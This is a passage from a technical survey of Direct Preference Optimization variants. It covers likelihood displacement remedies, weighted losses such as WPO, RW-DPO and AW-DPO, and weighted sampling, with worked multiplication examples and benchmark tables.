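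When the probability of 102 drops from 0.40 to 0.147 in the opening example, the added term rises by α and the DPO loss falls by 0.139. The total loss therefore rises if α = 1, so training does not favour the drop, but it still falls if α = 0.1, and the added term then fails to prevent the drop.

A large α also has a drawback. Cho and colleagues note that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term pushes the chosen answer up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its share of the update grows as DPO's updates shrink. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Plain DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers. Adding the term brought the chosen answers close to a probability of 100% and moved the model far from the reference.

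Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the method to the observation that DPO can lose accuracy on pairs with small edit distances. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen answer falls below its reference probability. The penalty is λβ times the fall in log-probability. With λ = 5, the opening example has a margin of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and a loss of 0.798, which is higher than at the start of training.

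Cho and colleagues object that this penalty is incomplete. If the probability of 102 stays at exactly 0.40 while that of 112 falls towards zero, no penalty applies, and the freed probability can all go to other answers. The loss can decrease even when 102 becomes less likely. With log-ratios of −1 for 102 and −10 for 112, the margin after the penalty is 0.4 and the loss is 0.513. In their small-scale test, DPO-Positive kept the probabilities of the chosen answers from falling but in one case hardly raised them.

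Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. Pushing the rejected answer's probability to zero then lowers the loss by only a limited amount. With an equal mixture, the opening example has a loss of 0.71, again higher than at the start. The table compares the remedies on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

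| Method | IFEval, 0.5 billion | IFEval, 7 billion | GSM8K, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Neither older remedy beat DPO in all three columns. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so gaps of a point or less could be due to chance.

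The likelihood term has done better where displacement is severe. In the refusal experiment, it stopped the drop in refusal rates, though filtering the pairs raised the rates further. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, borrowed DPO-Positive's idea and added the term only for chosen answers whose likelihood had fallen below the reference model's. They had a model insert small errors into correct solution steps, changing around ten tokens in each, and trained on these pairs and ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions. Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K and from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH. Nearly identical pairs can therefore be useful if something keeps the correct answer from becoming less likely, although these scores reflect the whole method and not just the added term.

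### Restraining the answers outside the pair

Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) changes the part of DPO's loss that leaves answers outside the training pairs unconstrained. Guo and colleagues show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as a sum of two parts. The first raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how often labellers prefer it. The second keeps the log-ratios of all answers close together and needs no labels. Ordinary DPO estimates both parts from the training pairs alone, so the second part doesn't constrain answers outside those pairs.

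PRO extends the restraint to every answer. There are too many possible answers to list, so it groups the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the labelled answers' total probability. For the pair of 102 and 112, the hyper response has a probability of 0.20 in the reference model and 0.846 in the model that went wrong. One version of PRO is equivalent to DPO with extra pairs, in which each labelled answer ties with the hyper response.

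Guo and colleagues prove that the loss has an optimum if the restraint is strong enough. For a single pair, the ratio of probability to reference probability at that optimum is highest for the chosen answer, lower for the hyper response and lowest for the rejected answer. The failed model cannot be the optimum, because the chosen answer, 102, had shrunk to 0.37 times its reference probability while the other answers had grown to 4.2 times theirs. At the optimum, 102 must be more likely than it was in the reference model, because it has the highest ratio and the probabilities must sum to one.

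As a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, its answers became much longer and its win rate fell with DPO, while both stayed steady with PRO. Guo and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with several values of β and reported each method's best results. PRO beat DPO by 20.2 to 18.4 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 and by 29.0 to 19.2 on IFEval, but scored slightly lower on ARC, 61.3 to 61.8.

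PRO is itself sensitive to the weight of the restraint. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good answers and trained on single labelled answers. With the β that had worked best on the full data, PRO won only 5.6% of comparisons. Increasing the restraint raised that to 57.2%.

### When the model cannot represent the preferences

Displacement depends on the path training takes through the possible models, whereas misspecification, discussed earlier, affects where training ends. When a model's parameters cannot reproduce the true rewards, DPO produces the closest fit to the comparisons in the dataset, which can be a worse model than the one it started from.

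Gopalan and colleagues prove this using three answers with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Let these be "102", "about 100" and "112", each with a starting probability of one third. The model has a single parameter, θ, and gives "102" a score of −θ, "about 100" a score of θ and "112" a fixed score of 0. Making the rounded answer more likely therefore always makes the exact one less likely. The table shows the result of DPO with β = 1 when nearly all comparisons are of one kind.

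| Most common comparison | "102" | "about 100" | "112" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| "about 100" against "112" | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| "102" against "about 100" | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 2.20 |

In the middle row, labellers rightly prefer "about 100" to "112". DPO fits that preference by raising θ, which reverses the order of the two best answers and lowers the average reward. More data or better optimisation would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited clean data and an exact minimum of the loss. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not lower the average reward below its starting value, because leaving the model unchanged is always an option.

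Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each stored answer. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the model cannot express, and a penalty stops them from absorbing the rest. In this example, the rewards of 3, 2 and 1 split into (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the model can express, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which the added numbers absorb. The model's part favours "102". They prove that AuxDPO's optimum comes arbitrarily close to RLHF's when β is large, which keeps the model near the reference.

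They tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, which was 25.4% before training.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The gain is large, especially for training on unrelated data, but it does not establish that misspecification was limiting DPO. The extra numbers also make the loss more flexible, which might help for other reasons.

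### Updates that fade while the ranking is still wrong

DPO's scaling factor shrinks as the model improves on the reference model, even if the rejected answer is still more likely than the chosen one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026). In their example, the chosen answer's log-probability is 3 below the rejected answer's in the reference model and 1 below it after some training. The rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely, but with β = 1 the margin is 2 and the scaling factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119.

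With β = 0.1 the factor would still be 0.45, so short answers are hardly affected. The difference can be much larger for long answers. If it went from −30 to −10, the factor would again be 0.119.

Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues found that a reference model ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs wrongly, even though it had already had preference training with SimPO. This helps explain the gap described earlier between a Mistral model's implicit rewards and its actual probabilities.

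Whether the fading is a fault depends on the goal. If 88% of labellers prefer the chosen answer, a margin of 2 is optimal under the RLHF objective, and DPO is right to stop there. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that RLHF can also produce a model that prefers the rejected answer when the reference model strongly favours it. But in multiplication, stopping early is a failure, because the developer wants 102 whatever the reference model favoured.

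Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, changes one line of the loss. When the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, HyPO replaces its preference with a tie. In their example, this raises the scaling factor from 0.119 to 0.731. With otherwise identical settings, HyPO raised the share of correctly ranked test pairs from 55.9% to 60.4% and won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO.

The paper's headline result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but the method that achieved it also used a stronger reference model and a larger target margin. On Llama-3 models, the complete method scored 8.9 points above DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and 4.7 points above it without those two additions.

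Sun's method is also abbreviated DPOP, but it is different from DPO-Positive. As long as the trained model assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer in a pair than to the preferred one, Sun's method adds a penalty on the answer that the reference model would produce by always taking its most probable next token.

HyPO assumes that the labels are right. If someone has wrongly marked 112 as chosen and the reference model correctly prefers 102, DPO's updates shrink early, which limits how far the model learns the error, whereas HyPO keeps training the model towards the wrong answer.

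## How does weighted contrastive learning compare with DPO?

DPO's scaling factor already gives larger updates to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, but it depends only on that ranking. Weighted contrastive learning adds a factor w to carry other information:

loss = −w · log σ(margin)

A developer can set the weight w by the severity of the error, the gap between the two answers' reward scores, the reliability of the label, or the current model's probability of giving these answers. When trained on stored answers, the two weighted methods that researchers have compared most directly with DPO beat it by three to six points on AlpacaEval 2, but neither improved consistently on other tests.

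### What a weight can change

With β = 0.1, doubling the weight on the pair of 102 and 112 doubles the first update, from 0.05η to 0.10η. On average, this has the same effect as drawing the pair twice as often.

Weighting the comparisons may not change the margin that training converges to. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer 102 to 112, so that DPO's best margin is 1. If all these comparisons get double weight, the best margin is still 1, because both sides of the disagreement count double. The weight then affects only how fast the model learns this preference and how much priority the pair gets when the model cannot fit every pair. If only the minority's comparisons get half weight, the odds in favour of 102 rise from 2.7 to 5.4 and the best margin rises to 1.69. Weighting by severity therefore mostly affects which pairs get priority, while weighting by label reliability can change the preference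 the model learns.

A weight on a pair scales the updates to both answers equally. Weights on individual answers can penalise 112 and 92 by different amounts when both are paired with the same correct answer. Weights on tokens multiply each token's contribution to the log-ratio. In the earlier example of "102 apples" and "112 apples", a weight of zero on "apples" would stop DPO from lowering the probability of a word that was right in both answers.

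### A weighted loss for a group of answers

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, replaced DPO's pair with a group of answers to the same prompt. They first called the method SWEPO. Its weighted version works as follows:

1. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the program computes the average score for the prompt.
2. Answers above the average form the good set, and the rest form the bad set.
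3. Each answer gets the weight wᵢ = exp(α · dᵢ), where dᵢ is the distance between its score and the average, and α is a setting.
4. The program multiplies this weight by exp(sᵢ), where sᵢ is β times the answer's log-ratio. Call the product uᵢ.

The loss for the prompt is then

loss = −log (sum of uᵢ over the good answers / sum of uᵢ over all answers)

With one good answer, one bad answer and equal weights, this is exactly DPO's loss. The gradient with respect to sᵢ is

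- pᵢ − qᵢ for a good answer
- pᵢ for a bad answer

where pᵢ is the answer's share of the total over all answers and qᵢ is its share of the total over good answers.

In this example, 102 is the good answer and 112 and 92 are the bad ones. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the shares depend only on the weights. Training moves each sᵢ against its gradient, which raises sᵢ for 102 and lowers it for the other two.

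| Weights on 102, 112 and 92 | Gradient for 102 | Gradient for 112 | Gradient for 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| 1, 1, 2 | −3/4 | +1/4 | +1/2 |
| 4, 1.4, 2.8 | −0.51 | +0.17 | +0.34 |

Doubling the weight on 92 strengthens the push against it, but weakens the push against 112 by a quarter. The extra push against 92 lasts until exp(s) for 92 is half that for 112. With β = 0.1, this happens when 92's probability, relative to the reference model, has fallen by a factor 1,024 times as large as 112's.

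The bottom row uses the method's own rule, with reward scores of 10, 5 and 3 and α = 0.35. The correct answer gets the largest weight because it is furthest from the average, yet the push on it is weaker than with equal weights. This is because a large weight on the only good answer makes the loss smaller, as if the model already favoured that answer. Gupta and colleagues say the weights emphasise outliers, but this does not hold for a good answer when it is the only one. With only two answers, both are equally far from the average, so the weights cancel and the method is the same as DPO.

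An appendix to the paper gives another version of the rule, in which dᵢ is negative for answers below the average. The worst answers then get the smallest weights, and 112 counts twice as much as 92. Likelihood displacement can still occur with either version, as it can with DPO.

Gupta and colleagues compared the losses on UltraFeedback. The table includes Arena-Hard, a chat test built from difficult user requests.

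| Model and test | DPO | Group loss, equal weights | Group loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 12.7 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, about half the improvement came from using more answers and half from the weights. Scores on Arena-Hard hardly improved. A version that compared one chosen answer with several rejected ones, as in the multiplication example, scored 15.2 with Mistral and 17.3 with Llama, so adding wrong answers alone did not clearly improve on DPO.

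The lead over DPO was larger when the starting model had written the answers itself. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO scored 40.3, the unweighted group loss 49.0 and the weighted group loss 52.1. But Gupta and colleagues copied that DPO score from the SimPO paper, so differences in data or tuning may account for part of the gap. The comparison between the weighted and unweighted group losses is more reliable.

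### Is severity the right weight?

If a model learns more from near-misses than from obvious errors, as the earlier experiments on mathematics suggest, a larger weight on 92 is a poor choice because it reduces the influence of the more instructive mistake.

How often the model makes each error also matters. The reference model writes 112 with probability 0.40 and 92 with probability 0.15. Even if 92 did twice as much harm as 112 each time, its expected harm would be 0.30, compared with 0.40 for 112. To get the larger weight based on expected harm, 92 would have to be about 2.7 times as harmful as 112.

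The case for weighting errors by severity is stronger when a rare error, such as a tenfold overdose in medical advice, is far worse than the common ones. Even then, pushing hard against an answer the model almost never gives mainly raises the probability of whatever the model already favours, because of the squeezing effect described earlier.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, used severity to select wrong solutions to mathematics problems and then to weight them. Their verifier gives each solution six error scores, for its final answer, logic, calculations, meaning, completeness and order of steps. The solution's "wrongness" score is a weighted average of the six. In their example, a shopper buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with $20. The wrong solution correctly finds the discounted price of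 $10.80, but then subtracts the full price of $12 from $20. Its wrongness is 0.37, mostly because of the final answer.

They began with about 600,000 solutions and kept some 10,000 pairs. The rejected solution in each had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear fault in logic or structure. This removes both trivial and hopeless errors. The weight on each pair starts from

wrongness + (1 − confidence) + perplexity / 100

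where confidence is based on the model's probability for the final answer, and perplexity measures how surprising the whole solution is to the model. Perplexity typically ran from 5 to 150, so it can change the sum by up to 1.45, while wrongness can change it by only 0.4 after the selection. The weight may therefore depend more on how unlikely the text is than on how wrong it is. It also rises as confidence falls, although the selection step looks for errors that the model makes confidently.

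The weights change each pair's influence only mildly. Lu and colleagues divide each weight by the batch average, keep only 30% of its difference from 1, and limit the result to between 0.5 and 2. A pair with twice the average weight then counts 1.3 times as much as an average pair, and no pair counts less than 0.7 times as much. The table compares this method with DPO on pairs drawn at random, using only the correctness of the final answer. All the models have 1.5 billion parameters.

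| Starting model and test | Before DPO | DPO, random pairs | DPO, selected and weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Same model after mathematics SFT, MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| Same model after mathematics SFT, GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

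The gains over random pairs are 1.6 to 3.0 points, larger than the variation between seeds. But Lu and colleagues changed both the selection and the weights and never tested either alone. Since the weights differ so little, the selection probably accounts for most of the improvement. The result supports training on moderate errors but gives little evidence for weighting errors by severity.

### Weighting by what the model would write

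*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses weights to make off-policy pairs resemble on-policy ones. If the current model repeatedly wrote two answers to a prompt, and training used them only when they matched a stored labelled pair, each pair would turn up in proportion to the product of the model's probabilities for its two answers, π(chosen) · π(rejected). Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) skips the sampling and gives each stored pair a weight based on these two probabilities.

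The product of an answer's token probabilities is tiny for long answers, so WPO averages over tokens. It divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens at that point, and the answer's weight is the geometric mean of these ratios. The sum is the expected probability of a token sampled from the model, so the model's typical answers get a weight near 1. A pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights.

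In the multiplication example, the first token is 1 with probability 0.80, 9 with probability 0.15 and something else with probability 0.05. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.665 if the off-topic reply always begins with the same token. The ratio is then 1.20 for the 1, 0.23 for the 9 and 1 for every later token. This gives 102 and 112 a weight of 1.06 each, and 92 a weight of 0.47. The pair of 102 and 112 therefore counts 2.2 times as much as the pair of 102 and 92, which is the opposite of the severity weighting above.

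Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on UltraFeedback pairs written by other models and on a hybrid set that combined the starting model's answers with GPT-4's. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores, averaged over five seeds.

| Model and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, other models' answers | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, other models' answers | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Mistral-7B, hybrid | 37.9 | 42.0 |
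| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, hybrid | 44.2 | 45.8 |

Without the adjustment for typical token probabilities, Mistral's score with other models' answers was only 22.0. The weights also raised scores with other losses, from 25.0 to 29.4 for IPO and from 14.9 to 21.1 for KTO, though SimPO gained only 0.4.

The same study tested weighting by each answer alone. Weighting by the rejected answer worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the chosen answer did worse than DPO in most settings. Only the weights differed between conditions, so this is good evidence that a wrong answer is most useful when the model would plausibly write it.

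The gains did not extend to knowledge and reasoning. Across six tests, including GSM8K and MMLU, DPO had the higher average in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. WPO trailed DPO most on GSM8K with the hybrid data, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.1% after DPO and 66.7% after WPO.

### Does WPO correct for the right thing?

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that WPO leaves out half of the correction. In statistics, the standard way to make data from one source resemble another is importance weighting, which divides the new probability by the old one. For a preference pair, the weight would be

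π(chosen) · π(rejected) / [π_source(chosen) · π_source(rejected)]

where π_source is the model that wrote the answers. WPO uses only the numerator, so its correction is exact only if the source was equally likely to write every answer.

If the reference model itself had written the stored answers, the file would contain 112 about 2.7 times as often as 92. Training would start with no mismatch to correct, so the proper weights at the start would all be 1. WPO's basic formula would instead multiply the existing imbalance by another 2.7, making 112 count about seven times as much as 92. Zhou and colleagues' derivation avoids this by treating the file as a list in which each pair appears once, but the model that wrote the answers still determines which pairs it contains.

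The proper weight can become very large. If the current model gives each token 1.05 times the probability that the source model did, the ratio for a 200-token answer is about 17,000, and a few such pairs would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues use importance weights to retrain the reward model in RLHF. In their language-model experiments, they flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which reduces a ratio of 17,000 to 1.01. Computing the weights also requires the source model's probabilities, which are often unavailable for public datasets.

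Their experiments included WPO and DPO as baselines, using answers from the starting model. WPO won three of the six comparisons. On summarisation, it led by 47.0% to 43.7% with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters, but on a chat task with Qwen2.5 it trailed by 64.5% to 67.6%. Most settings had only one run, but the mixed results fit the objection, since WPO's weights had little mismatch to correct in these data.

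### When the label itself may be wrong

DPO's scaling factor makes mislabelled pairs a particular problem. Suppose someone marks 112 as chosen and 102 as rejected, but the model has learned from other data that 102 is better. If the margin for the recorded label is −2, the factor is 0.88, so the wrong label produces nearly a full update.

The simplest remedies assume that a known share ε of all labels is wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO) adds the loss for the recorded label, weighted by 1 − ε, to the loss for the reversed label, weighted by ε. If ε is 0.2, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, even when every recorded label agrees. Robust DPO (rDPO) adjusts the loss so that random label errors cancel on average. Both methods apply the same ε to every label, whether it is doubtful or sound.

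Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gave each pair its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1. Their method, RW-DPO, models the probability of the recorded label as

w · σ(margin) + (1 − w) · σ(−margin)

At w = 1 this is DPO. At w = 0.5 the probability is always one half, so the pair has no effect. Below 0.5 the pair pushes the model in the opposite direction. For the mislabelled pair above, the scaling factor is 0.88 at w = 1, 0.17 at w = 0.75, 0 at w = 0.5 and −0.12 at w = 0.

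RW-DPO estimates these weights from the model's margins. It starts with ordinary DPO, then measures how strongly each pair's margin contradicts its label, relative to the spread of margins in the file. Pairs whose margins agree with the label, or contradict it only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1, while stronger contradictions get lower weights. Training then continues with the new weights, and the program updates them again.

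The drawback is that a large negative margin can mean either that the label is wrong, or that the label is right and the model still makes the mistake the pair should correct. DPO gives such pairs more weight, while RW-DPO gives them less. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can separate the two cases from a single label. When correct and reversed labels are equally common, even a method given the true preference probabilities has an error rate of 12% at a true margin of 2 or −2, and does no better than chance at a margin of zero. A verifier avoids this difficulty for a question such as 17 × 6.

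Luo and colleagues reversed some of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, judged by a reward model and averaged over three seeds. PLC-DPO is another method that corrects individual labels.

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
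| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

DPO lost about 15 points when 30% of the labels were reversed, while RW-DPO and PLC-DPO lost nothing. RW-DPO flagged only 30–31% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the others. PLC-DPO corrected reversed pairs no more often than random selection would have, but it did equally well. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had reversed no labels, so the benefit cannot come only from finding reversed labels. UltraFeedback may contain many doubtful labels of its own, or smaller updates on contradicted pairs may help for another reason.

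RW-DPO targeted errors much better in simulations with a simple linear model. When only clear-cut preferences were reversed, it flagged 95% of the reversed labels and under 1% of the correct ones. The paper's guarantees also concern linear models and do not cover the settings Luo and colleagues used for the language model.

### Weights within an answer

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, trained models to reason about whether a request was harmful before responding. They then divided each answer into its reasoning and its final response. In about 15% of the remaining failures, the reasoning was sound but the response was unsafe, or the reverse.

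Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) computes separate DPO losses for an answer's reasoning and its response. A judge model scores the harmfulness of each part in the chosen and rejected answers, and AW-DPO weights each part's loss by that part's share of the total difference in harmfulness. If the rejected reasoning scores 1 point worse than the chosen one, and the rejected response scores 3 points worse, the weights are 0.25 for the reasoning and 0.75 for the response.

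The table compares AW-DPO with a DPO baseline. The baseline follows ordinary safety SFT, while AW-DPO follows SFT on answers that include reasoning, so they differ in more than the weights. Attack success is the average share of harmful requests that produced harmful content, so lower is better. Most of the tests included attempts to disguise the request.

| Model | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, AW-DPO | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, AW-DPO |
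|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.11% | 3.41% | 41.45% | 45.23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04% | 0.58% | 50.64% | 48.52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00% | 0.81% | 57.98% | 58.27% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.78% | 0.91% | 41.45% | 54.70% |

The two large improvements in safety came mainly from requests in other languages, where attack success fell from 26.4% to 4.1% for Llama-2 and from 13.4% to 1.7% for Mistral. Plain DPO did better on several other measures. With Llama-2, it was safer on undisguised requests (6.6% against 8.4%) and persuasion attempts (1.5% against 2.8%). With Llama-3.2, it was safer on encoded requests (0% against 1.4%) and scored two points higher on MMLU.

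Mistral's 13-point gain on MMLU is doubtful. The paper reports the same average and standard deviation for DPO on Mistral as for DPO on Llama-2, which suggests a copying error. For the two newer Llama models, DPO already blocked about 99% of attacks, so AW-DPO had little left to improve.

### Separate weights without pairs

All these methods need at least one good and one bad answer to the same prompt. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) removed that requirement. It extends expectation–maximisation, a family of training methods that had previously only raised the likelihood of good answers, to use bad answers as well. The developer can control how much each kind of answer influences training, and the method can learn stably from bad answers alone.

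The multiplication prompt shows how a restraint can make this possible. Consider the loss

−a · log π(102) + b · log π(112) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where a and b are the weights on good and bad answers, and the KL divergence is an average over the reference model's answers. Without the KL term, the probability of 112 would fall without limit, as in the earlier examples of unbounded training. With it, the loss has a finite optimum as long as b is below 0.40, the reference probability of 112.

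| Weights | 102 | 112 | 92 | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| a = 0, b = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Training on the bad answer alone makes 112 less likely, but some of the probability it loses goes to 92 and the off-topic reply. When the good answer is added, all of that probability goes to 102. Separate weights are therefore useful when a developer has many recorded errors and few corrections, but they do not replace the information in a correct answer.

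### What the extra weights cost

WPO adds the least overhead of these methods because it computes its weights from probabilities that training already produces. The weighted group loss needs a numerical score for every answer, AW-DPO needs a judge for each part of an answer, and Lu and colleagues' verifier needs a worked reference solution. A scoring mistake also has a larger effect than in DPO, where it can at worst reverse a pair. In the group loss with α = 1, scoring an answer 3 points too far from the average multiplies its weight by 20.

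Extreme weights also waste data. If a batch of 64 pairs contains 63 with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 100, it is statistically worth about 2.6 equally weighted pairs. AW-DPO's formula can produce large weights when the harm differences for the response and its reasoning have opposite signs. If the rejected response is 5 points more harmful than the chosen one but its reasoning is 4 points less harmful, the weights are 5 and −4. Clipping or flattening the weights prevents large values but brings the method closer to DPO.

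Each method except WPO also adds settings to tune. RW-DPO has two settings, which control how strongly the model must contradict a label before the label's weight falls and when a label can be reversed. Lu and colleagues chose six weights for the verifier's error scores, thresholds for selecting pairs and three settings for limiting the weights. If the average weight is not 1, the method also changes the overall size of the updates. If DPO's learning rate was too high or too low, this change can improve results and be mistaken for a benefit of the weights. A fair comparison therefore keeps the pairs the same and scales the weights to average 1.

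## How does weighted sampling compare with DPO?

Weighted sampling changes how often training draws each stored example, which on average has the same effect as weighting the loss. The choice of loss matters more. With an SFT loss, weighted sampling can favour good answers but cannot push down the probability of an error, whereas with DPO's loss it determines which errors appear in the preference pairs. SFT on selected answers has beaten plain DPO in some experiments, and drawing harder errors has improved DPO by about two to six points on AlpacaEval 2.

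### Why drawing and weighting agree on average

Suppose a file has N examples. Example i has the loss ℓᵢ and a fixed weight wᵢ, which is zero or positive, and the weights add up to W. A developer who weights the loss follows the gradient

(1/N) · (w₁∇ℓ₁ + w₂∇ℓ₂ + … + w_N∇ℓ_N)

A developer who weights the sampling draws example i with probability wᵢ/W and uses its ordinary gradient, ∇ℓᵢ. The expected gradient is

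(w₁/W)∇ℓ₁ + (w₂/W)∇ℓ₂ + … + (w_N/W)∇ℓ_N

which is the first expression multiplied by N/W. This constant is one divided by the average weight. It is the same for every example and at every point in training, so both methods move in the same average direction and have the same minimum. If the weights average 1, the average updates also have the same size. The proof works for any loss, including SFT's and DPO's.

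In *MARD*, Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) used this equivalence to train a model that predicts how two drugs interact. They gave each DPO pair a weight between 0 and 1, based on how much better a separate model rated the reasoning in the chosen answer. Their program multiplies each pair's loss by its weight if the training library allows it, and otherwise draws pairs in proportion to their weights. No weight is above 1 and about 11% are zero, so the average is below 1. At the same learning rate, the sampling version therefore takes larger steps on average, although an optimiser that rescales updates may offset this.

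### Where they differ in practice

The proof covers only the average update, and the noise around that average can differ between weighted sampling and weighted losses. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs contain serious errors and have a weight of 5.5, while the other 90 have a weight of 0.5, so the average weight is 1. If every pair's gradient has length 1, the average squared length of a one-pair update is 3.25 with weighted losses and 1 with weighted sampling, so sampling is less noisy. But if the model has already learned the serious pairs and their gradients are close to zero, the average is about 0.225 with weighted losses and 0.45 with weighted sampling. Sampling is then noisier, because 55% of its draws are serious pairs, which now barely change the model.

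Sampling also repeats some examples and misses others. In 100 draws from this file, each serious pair comes up 5.5 times on average, and about 55 of the 90 mild pairs never come up. Repetition can encourage memorisation, but it also lets DPO recalculate its scaling factor between updates. In the earlier softmax model, with β = 1 and a step size of 1, one update with a weight of 5 raises a new pair's margin from 0 to 5. Five ordinary updates raise it to only 2.4, because the scaling factor shrinks after each one. With small steps, the two approaches give almost the same margin.

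Weighted sampling also differs from WPO when the weights change during training. WPO can recalculate its weights at each step, but a sampler needs them before it draws, so the developer has to either run the current model over all the candidates or accept outdated weights. Running the model takes little compute for five candidate answers to one prompt, but a lot for a whole file.

Weighted sampling can't reproduce a negative loss weight, because the lowest possible sampling probability is zero, at which training ignores 112. A weight of −1 on the SFT loss for 112 gives the unbounded push described at the start. Weighted sampling can push 112 down directly only if the sampled example enters a loss with a term for bad answers, such as DPO's.

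### Success conditioning

Success conditioning is weighted sampling with a weight of 1 for each of the model's successful answers and 0 for each failure, followed by SFT. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, compare it with methods that also use the failures. Let Q(y) be the probability that a judge passes answer y, and let V be the model's expected success, which is the average of Q over its answers. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, success conditioning produces

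π₊(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · Q(y) / V

Suppose a careless judge passes the answer 102 in 90% of cases, 112 in 30%, and 92 and the off-topic reply in 10% each. The starting model's expected success is 0.50. Success conditioning raises the probability of 102 from 0.40 to 0.40 × 0.9 / 0.50 = 0.72, and expected success also rises to 0.72.

The improvement equals the variance of Q across the starting model's answers divided by V, which is 0.112 / 0.50 = 0.224 here. It is largest when the model's answers vary widely in quality. Because a variance is never negative, success conditioning cannot lower expected success in this ideal setting. Sarangi and Sinha credit the general result, which also covers tasks with several steps, to a 2026 paper by Russo.

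DPO can use the same judgments if the developer pairs passed answers with failed ones at random. Sarangi and Sinha prove that its loss is then lowest when

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · [Q(y) / (1 − Q(y))]^(1/β)

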